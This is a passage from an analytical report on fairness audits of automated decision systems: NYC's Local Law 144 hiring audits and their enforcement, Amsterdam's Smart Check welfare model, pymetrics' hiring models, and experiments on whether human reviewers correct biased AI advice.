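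In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. A single low ratio is enough to put an audit in this group, so the 53% can be consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386. If low ratios occurred at that rate and were scattered at random, about four in ten audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one. Gerchick and colleagues also had a larger and more recent sample.

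All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Real racial gaps could explain this, but so could chance, because these comparisons involve more and smaller groups. The figure therefore does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. Holistic AI points out that the law gives no guidance on small samples. When Gerchick and colleagues counted the race comparisons and the combined comparisons separately, 41% of those with low ratios showed a non-white group selected at less than four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest had no clear pattern.

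Many audits did not follow the city's instructions. More than half contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule requires. Most of these ratios arose because auditors differed on which groups could serve as the comparison. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer started using the tool, although employers must publish it. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

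Some companies nevertheless made sweeping claims. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were free from the influence of bias, but its public summary did not appear to include how many people were in each group. News reports had encouraged this view of the audits by describing the law as a requirement to prove that hiring software was not racist or sexist.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

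Race or sex data were missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and in several for far more applicants than had provided them. The rule tells auditors to leave these people out of the calculations and report how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results:

selected / (known + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) / (known + unknown)

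Here "selected" and "known" count only applicants known to belong to the group. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 known members of a group, and there are 50 other applicants whose group is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate is 45/150, or 0.30. If it selected them all, the rate is 95/150, or 0.63. If the most selected group has a rate of 0.50, the published impact ratio is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90, but the true figure could be anything from 0.60 to 1.27. At the upper end, the other group would be the disadvantaged one, with a ratio of 0.50/0.63, or 0.79.

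The range is so wide because the calculation uses two extreme assumptions, about who the unknown applicants are and what happened to them. Relaxing either assumption narrows the range. The table keeps the other group's rate at 0.50 throughout.

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None belong to the group | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.60 to 1.27 |
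| 20 belong to the group, outcomes unknown | 0.38 to 0.54 | 0.75 to 1.08 |
| Any number belong to the group, 25 selected and 25 rejected | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.72 to 1.12 |

Across the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group in question, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both percentages count ratios that could be below 0.8, so neither estimates how many actually are.

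For small groups, even a modest amount of missing data can make the ratio meaningless. In another of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, and the sex or race of another 250 applicants is unknown. Depending on the missing data, the true selection rate for these women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%.

Auditors could reduce the uncertainty without asking anyone for their race. The tool's records show which applicants of unknown race it selected, as in the last row of the table. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing the selection rate for these applicants, though the law does not require it.

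### Invented and borrowed test data

An audit should normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. The city allows test data, meaning any other data, when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, but it does not specify how many records that takes. Of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not identify the source for the remaining 9%.

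Some audits used test data unrelated to the tool's behaviour. One used a random number generator to create applicants' scores. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so with enough of them every impact ratio will be close to 1, whatever the real tool does. Another audit's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Other test data contain real information but have serious limits. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System* covers software that checks coding tests for cheating. Nobody had recorded the candidates' sex or race, so the audit used inferred labels, which can hide a gap between groups when they are wrong. BABL AI thought the city would probably classify such data as test data. Groves and colleagues describe inference as prohibited under the law, but the rule's section on data doesn't mention it.

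HackerRank had no self-declared labels for its webcam monitoring either and used a public dataset instead, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)*. A public dataset may not represent the company's candidates, their cameras or their lighting. In both reports, BABL AI drew attention to the limited data but did not change its opinion.

These weaknesses matter most for audits done before a tool is released. A completely new tool has no historical data, so the first employer to use it must rely on test data. Historical data can provide stronger evidence, but it exists only after the tool has assessed real applicants.

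### Data pooled across employers

An employer can also rely on an audit that combines records from several employers, if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution. Suppose a retailer supplies records showing that the tool selected 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.6. The other employers supply records of 9,900 men and 9,900 women, with selection rates of 50% and 48%. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the retailer can publish it as the result of its own audit.

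Pooling data can be reasonable when each employer has too few applicants to analyze separately. But employers use different thresholds and hire for different jobs, so a reader needs to know how much of the data came from the employer in question. Gerchick and colleagues often could not determine this. They also found identical results in reports from different employers. The audits of the interview company HireVue's tools that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted probably shared some of the same analyses. The city's rule may well permit this, but a job seeker comparing those employers would learn little about how they differ. Records from individual employers are needed to determine whether pooling hides gaps in practice.

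### The State Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible breaches.

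The potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, data and methods, and publication, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They were not legal findings, and one company could account for several. The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. The comparison therefore shows that the department missed problems in published audits, but not how many employers failed to publish a required audit.

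The department relied mainly on complaints, but the complaints system worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Staff on the line told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Job seekers may also not know that a tool assessed them, or whether the law covers it, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply.

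The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources prevented it from doing more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified. These refusals make its statement about non-compliance hard to accept.

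Both accounts of the review come from firms that could gain clients if employers expected stricter enforcement. DLA Piper advises employers on complying with the law. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, whose audits made up a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

### Employers' objections and changes in 2026

Employers object to the cost and delay. The hospital group NYU Langone Health told the city that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year, and that waiting ten business days before using a tool would prolong staff shortages. It asked for an exemption for health care. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, cited the city's law and new duties in Illinois as evidence that compliance was becoming more complex.

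Another objection is that the law requires audits of software but not of the recruiters it replaces. One commenter on the draft rule argued that a recruiter who spends ten seconds on a CV may be more biased than a tool and leaves no record of their reasons. Wright and colleagues agree that job seekers cannot make an informed choice without information about the human alternative, and they recommend that employers report on it too.

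Publishing an audit also carries a legal risk, because a low ratio can serve as evidence for potential claimants. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) points out that the four-fifths rule both flags harmless practices and misses ones that deserve scrutiny. An employer could therefore be sued over a low ratio that arose by chance, while a real gap at another employer goes unnoticed because its ratio of 0.85 passes the rule. Federal agencies are less likely to act now that they have retreated from disparate impact, but workers and states can still sue.

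The department has promised to train staff, track complaints, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and consult the city's technology office. It also plans to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. These commitments address many of the Comptroller's criticisms, but they are not evidence that enforcement has improved.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and public report on how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. The study could help fill a gap in the evidence, since Gerchick and colleagues found no audits devoted to promotion.

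New York City's audit rule takes its racial and ethnic categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC has proposed to abolish. If the report is abolished, the city may need to write its own list of the groups that auditors must compare.

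## Systems checked before release and then observed in use

Researchers need results from both testing and real use of the same system to learn what a pre-deployment test misses. Few organisations let outsiders see both. Amsterdam's city government did for a model that screened welfare applications, and the hiring company pymetrics gave researchers access first to its tests and later to its records. Both tested their models for bias and corrected them before release, but gaps between groups appeared among real applicants.

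### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to replace the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did.

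An algorithm in the national childcare benefits system had contributed to a scandal in which nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud. For Smart Check, the city therefore chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each variable affects the score. The model used 15 variables, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers also tried to leave out proxies for them, such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

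The training data came from 3,400 past investigations and had two visible faults. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation, so it could reflect the caseworkers' biases.

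The city also consulted the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the Council still asked the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer, among others, approved the project.

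### The first test of Smart Check

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications that the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained the totals for several groups, which give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
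| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last against Dutch applicants. Such conflicts are common when base rates differ. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the data merited investigation.

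The city chose the second measure because it wanted every group to bear the same burden of needless investigations. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women.

This choice made the gap look smaller. Among people whose applications needed no investigation, the model flagged non-Dutch applicants 70% more often than Dutch ones. The chosen measure instead divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigation, and the non-Dutch group had more of these people.

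The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch applicants more often. The city needed this comparison to know whether the model was more or less biased than the process it would replace. Overall, the model's first version was more biased against vulnerable groups.

### Reweighting the training data

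The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. Suppose the data contain 100 investigations of people with a Western nationality, of which 40 found a problem, and 100 of people with a non-Western nationality, of which 60 did. A developer can make the two groups look alike with these weights:

| Past case | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
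|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Western, no problem | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |

A model trained on the weighted data is less likely to treat a variable as grounds for suspicion just because it is more common among people with a non-Western nationality.

The reweighting achieved its main goal of making the city's chosen measure almost equal for Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The disadvantage also grew for full-time parents, who had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

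Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, but the city went ahead. The city's tests showed that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

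### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran for a few months between April and August, though published accounts differ on the dates.

Bias reappeared, this time against other groups. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also increased the number of investigations, though the city had built it to reduce them. It was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation.

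The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance claims are hard to settle because the sources disagree on how the pilot worked. Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, whereas Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left nothing to compare it with.

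The city's uncertainty about bias is easier to understand, because a gap of 22% may not be statistically significant in a pilot of this size. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would not be significant (z = 1.4), but at 20% and 24.4% it would be (z = 2.1). Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the gap, so chance may partly explain the reversal.

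Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold. The model had learned from data in which most cases merited investigation, so it scored ordinary applicants too high, and raising the threshold would have solved this. The threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. It may have been chance, a difference between the new applicants and the earlier ones, or reweighting that was too strong for the new applicants.

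Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. Members of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

After stopping Smart Check, the city returned to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, criticised the decision for this reason. The city has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

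### Checks that could have found the reversal earlier

A second trial without consequences, on new applications, would have been the best way to test the corrected model. If the true rates of wrongful flags were 10% for men and 12.2% for women, the trial would have needed about 3,200 people of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, four times as many as the pilot could have included.

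Other problems could have been found without new applications. An evaluation of the training data could have shown that the share of investigation-worthy cases was far too high, which should have prompted the city to reset the threshold. Comparing the first test's results for parents and other applicants would have revealed the gap between them.

Reporters could examine Smart Check in this detail because the city cooperated. European data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned only totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The reporters had to trust the city, which could have changed the numbers. They saw no sign that it had, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

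### How pymetrics tested its models

pymetrics tested many models instead of one. The company sold employers a screening service in which applicants play short online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, it trained a model to tell the employer's successful staff, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players.

Pymetrics then ran each model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The model had to reach an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for both sex and race at two thresholds. If the model failed, pymetrics looked for a fairer version, and released no model if it found none. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests a new car undergoes before anyone drives it.

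Researchers at Northeastern University audited this process in 2020. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how the researchers inspected the code behind seven completed models, one of which came with its data. A grant from pymetrics to the university funded the audit, and the company paid it in full before seeing the findings. The researchers kept the right to publish negative results. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, though it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

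In their audit, Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also fed the system manipulated data about an employer's staff to see whether a dishonest client could obtain a biased model. Each time, the code either corrected the bias or rejected the model.

Nothing in the code stopped a data scientist from releasing an untested model, so pymetrics required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered these a reasonable safeguard.

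The auditors also examined how pymetrics handled games that players had skipped. Missing results were more common in some groups than in others, and pymetrics replaced them with the median for all players. When the auditors tried other ways of replacing missing results, the model they tested still met the four-fifths rule at all but the strictest thresholds.

pymetrics passed. The audit report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, in *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, concludes that the process produces models that conform to the four-fifths rule. That conclusion applies to the bias group. The auditors could not establish whether the bias group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. It consisted of past applicants to pymetrics' other clients who had chosen to state their sex and race.

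The contract also excluded some questions. The auditors agreed not to dispute the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of race and sex. They did not assess whether the games predicted performance at work. They also did not audit pymetrics' annual checks on real applicants, although they relied on these checks to answer their own concern about the bias group. The company told them that it withdrew and replaced any model that failed.

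### The arithmetic of pooling

pymetrics' own researchers later analysed the results of real applicants and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, recount. But they reported only totals across all jobs, which can hide gaps within each one. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

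| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, with a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.8). The totals are exactly equal because the gaps run in opposite directions. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses.

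Pooling can also create a gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the selection rate is 60% for both groups in one job and 20% for both groups in the other. If 150 people from group A and 50 from group B apply for the first job, and the numbers are reversed for the second, employers select 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 60 of 200 from group B. The pooled impact ratio is 0.6, although the ratio within each job is 1.

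US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job separately, but New York's rules let auditors merge records from several employers. A pooled ratio cannot show how applicants for any single job fared.

### 4.2 million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. These covered about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the results. On average, its models recommended about 58% of the applicants for a position, and employers usually rejected the others.

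The pooled results looked acceptable, with the models recommending 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The researchers then tested each position separately for adverse impact, correcting for the number of positions.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with enough data | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to them |
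|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, 136 of the 772 positions (17.6%) showed adverse impact against Black applicants. The corrected figure is the safer estimate of how common real gaps are, but a regulator deciding where to investigate might reasonably start with these 136 positions.

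The gaps in the affected positions averaged 29 percentage points. If the models for these positions had recommended Black applicants as often as the most selected group, they would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants. Spread over Black applicants' applications to all positions, that shortfall is only about 7 points. Few positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so the pooled ratio looked acceptable mainly because positions with small gaps diluted the large ones, and less because gaps in opposite directions cancelled out.

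Grouping the positions by occupation still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, one position in six showed adverse impact against Black applicants, yet the overall ratio for that occupation was 0.81. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants.

Gaps between men and women were rare, with only 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men. But the results were much worse for some combinations of race and sex. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women. The agreed scope of the 2020 audit excluded this combination and others.

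### How far the pymetrics figures can be trusted

The 10.6% figure is based on the 772 of the 1,746 positions that had enough data on Black applicants. About 60% of applicants gave no race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, because they could not count affected applicants whose race was unknown or positions with too little data. This is a good argument about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions could be higher or lower, because positions with little data and applicants who decline to state their race may differ from the rest.

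Some of the gaps may also be due to chance, because the highest selection rate in a position may be high by luck. The correction for multiple testing reduces false alarms but was not designed to address this.

The records also come from many countries, and London was the most common city among applicants, so the US four-fifths rule is a benchmark here but not always the relevant legal standard. The data end in 2022, shortly after another company bought pymetrics, and do not show how the product performs today.

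Even for US positions, the results do not prove unlawful discrimination. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how well applicants would have done the job, whether a less discriminatory model was available, or whom the employers hired. They also could not compare the models with the screening that employers would otherwise have used, which might have produced larger or smaller gaps.

It is unclear why models that passed a test before release produced gaps once in use. The most likely explanation is distribution shift, since a bias group with equal numbers from each race, drawn from many jobs and countries, may not resemble the people who apply to one bank or warehouse. Thresholds may also have contributed, because pymetrics tested its models at the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores, whereas the study counted any score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation, and some employers used other cut-offs.

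Before release, pymetrics could have reduced the risk by testing each model on past applicants for the same or a similar job, using the employer's threshold. If an employer had no such records, only a check of real applicants for each position could have found the gap. The company's annual checks were supposed to do this. The study did not examine how pymetrics developed or replaced its models, so it does not show whether those checks failed or whether the company later withdrew some of the affected models.

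### Applicants whom every employer's model rejects

The pymetrics records also showed that some people were recommended for none of the positions they applied for, a problem that an audit of one job, or even one employer, cannot detect. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the models' decisions had been unrelated and each had rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact benchmark, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejections than expected for every number of applications.

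One reason is that pymetrics stored an applicant's results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so a person who did badly in the games applied to the next employer with the same results. Pymetrics also used 42 models for positions at more than one company, so some applicants who thought they were getting a second chance received the same score again.

For comparison, the researchers analysed the field experiment that sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. Repeated rejections were about as common as would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The experiment covered only entry-level jobs and measured callbacks instead of recommendations, so the comparison is suggestive but does not isolate the effect of using a single provider.

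Applicants who were rejected repeatedly could still be recommended for other jobs. The researchers had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample, and each of the 939 people with results was recommended by at least 52 of them. But people apply for only a few jobs. In a simulation that let applicants choose from a wider but plausible set of positions, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

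Some of these applicants may have been poor candidates for every job they chose, but the data cannot show whether they were. The provider could have checked for the pattern before release by running the new model and its existing models on data from the same past players and counting the people rejected by every model. An employer cannot run this check because it does not have its competitors' models.

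### Student grants, face searches and job adverts

Three European cases also involve systems that caused or risked unequal treatment without anyone intending it, each at a different stage.

The Dutch student-grant agency used neutral criteria, such as distance from the parental home, to decide which students to check, but it checked students with a migration background more often. A comparison with national statistics on students' origins could have revealed this problem before the first check, without giving the agency any individual's ethnicity.

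British police use face-search software to compare a picture of an unknown person with stored photographs. In a study published in December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found that at some settings the software produced false matches more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. A laboratory can find this kind of fault before release by searching for people whose identity it already knows and counting the errors for each group. It needs to test the threshold that the police will use, because a lower threshold produces more leads but also more false matches.

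In 2025 equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's system discriminated indirectly by sex in deciding which users saw job adverts. Even if an employer writes a neutral advert and asks Facebook to show it to both men and women, the system may show it mostly to one sex because it predicts who will respond. Reading the advert or inspecting the employer's settings would not reveal this, so a tester has to place adverts for different jobs with identical targeting instructions and compare the audiences they reach. Facebook could run a similar comparison on past user data before it changes the system, but outsiders can usually test only the live service.

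### Which cases become public

Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that discrimination can only really be determined once it has occurred. The cases here support the weaker claim that some gaps are hard to measure before release. Smart Check's first test found a nearly twofold gap between Western and non-Western applicants before the results had consequences for anyone. A laboratory can also measure false matches before they affect anyone. The gaps that pymetrics' tests missed depended more on who applied for each job, which a test before release can only estimate.

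Published cases cannot show how often early tests succeed, because organisations have little reason to announce a system they repaired or abandoned before release. Journalists and researchers mostly study systems in use, so the public record contains many failures that tests missed and few that tests caught. Amsterdam was an exception partly because it believed its model was fair and wanted to demonstrate that.

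Some organisations have no early results to publish. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Their failures are therefore not evidence of how well testing works.

pymetrics' records have the same gap, since they contain only models that passed its test and went into use. If the test rejected hundreds of biased models, it prevented a great deal of harm despite the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants. If it rejected almost none, it did little. The company could help settle the question by publishing how many models it had corrected or discarded, along with their impact ratios before and after.

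## Human and institutional oversight: experiments and inspections

When a test before release misses a gap, as happened at pymetrics and in Amsterdam's pilot, people and institutions must catch the problem while the system is in use. A reviewer, such as a recruiter, can overrule individual recommendations, while an institution, such as a compliance team, an equality body or a court, supervises the whole system. Lawmakers rely heavily on reviewers, but experiments suggest that reviewers rarely correct a biased system.

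### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination. The design must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
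- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

The Act also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Like the other high-risk requirements, these rules will apply to hiring and credit systems from December 2027. EDRi points out that a system already on the market by then may be exempt unless the provider substantially modifies it, and that public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

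Article 14 of the AI Act covers what overseers are able to do. A provider can comply without showing that real reviewers notice bias, so The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for compulsory tests of the oversight itself.

### Reviewers who copied the bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment led from the University of Washington in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people in the US to screen CVs for 16 occupations. The participants came from an online research panel, and few would have been professional recruiters. For each job they had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three men to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. A sensible choice of three from the four qualified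 candidates therefore included two from one group and one from the other.

Each participant chose candidates once without advice and three times with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or extremely biased. The moderately biased recommendations copied or reversed the preferences of three real language models. The table shows how often participants chose more white than non-white candidates.

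| AI recommendations | Higher-paid jobs | Lower-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favoured the others | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| No white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The researchers compared each kind of biased advice with no advice and with neutral advice. Of these 16 comparisons, 13 were statistically significant.

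The 90% figure highlighted in the paper's abstract implies that participants advanced about 95% of the white candidates and 55% of the others, an impact ratio of 0.58; it is not itself a selection rate. Under moderate bias in favour of white candidates, the ratio in higher-paid jobs was about 0.71, so even a realistic level of bias would have brought the ratio for final decisions below four-fifths.

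A low opinion of the advice did not reliably protect participants from its influence. Among those who called it unimportant, extreme bias that matched common stereotypes about race and status changed choices by only 4 percentage points on average, while extreme bias that contradicted those stereotypes changed them by 49 points. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people resist bias they expect but overlook other kinds.

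The experiment's design made the advice easy to follow. The four candidates were equally good, so participants had little reason to depart from the system's recommendations, and each participant saw the extreme bias on only one screen, where the system recommended two men. Recruiters might overrule the system more often when candidates differ in quality. The findings apply better to borderline applicants, whose selection is most likely to depend on a score.

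### Professionals who often ignored the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

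The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed. One group decided alone. A second received grades from a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality, and a third received grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

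The professionals gave the advice little weight. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair system no more often than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always accepting either system's advice.

Even this weak influence changed which groups were disadvantaged. Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. The generic system turned women's advantage into a disadvantage, even though the professionals could overrule it. The Commission's own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

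Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, but their data support a weaker claim. Participants' previously stated preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair system, the generic system and no system, so the AI neither reduced nor increased the effect of their biases.

Participants in the two experiments differed in how closely they followed advice, perhaps because the Commission's participants could earn money by choosing well and saw applicants who really differed. In both experiments, biased advice shifted decisions towards the group it favoured. People who ignore some of this advice do not necessarily correct its bias. In the earlier call-centre example, the scorer rejected 18 of 50 qualified women and 10 of 50 qualified men. If a recruiter reinstated one in five of those rejected, regardless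 of sex, about 14 women and 8 men would still be rejected. To close the gap, the recruiter would have to reinstate eight more women than men, which requires knowing which rejections were mistakes.

### Group patterns and single cases

A recruiter who reviews one application at a time is unlikely to notice a gap in selection rates between men and women. Suppose a scorer advances 48% of men and 36% of women, and a recruiter reviews its decisions on ten men and ten women each week. In an average week, the scorer advances about five of the men and four of the women. In more than a third of weeks, at least as many women as men will advance by chance. The recruiter would need results for about 265 people of each sex, or half a year of reviews, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with a significance test.

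Each decision can also look reasonable by itself. If a woman scores 68 against a threshold of 70, her file does not show that the scorer deducted points for a career break, or that few male applicants have had one.

Reviewers are better at catching errors that are visible in a single case. The Parliament Magazine cites child welfare specialists who corrected an algorithm's bad advice and chatbot users who spot factual mistakes. Both groups can compare the output with what they already know, whereas a recruiter usually has no independent evidence of how an applicant would perform.

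### Warnings and training

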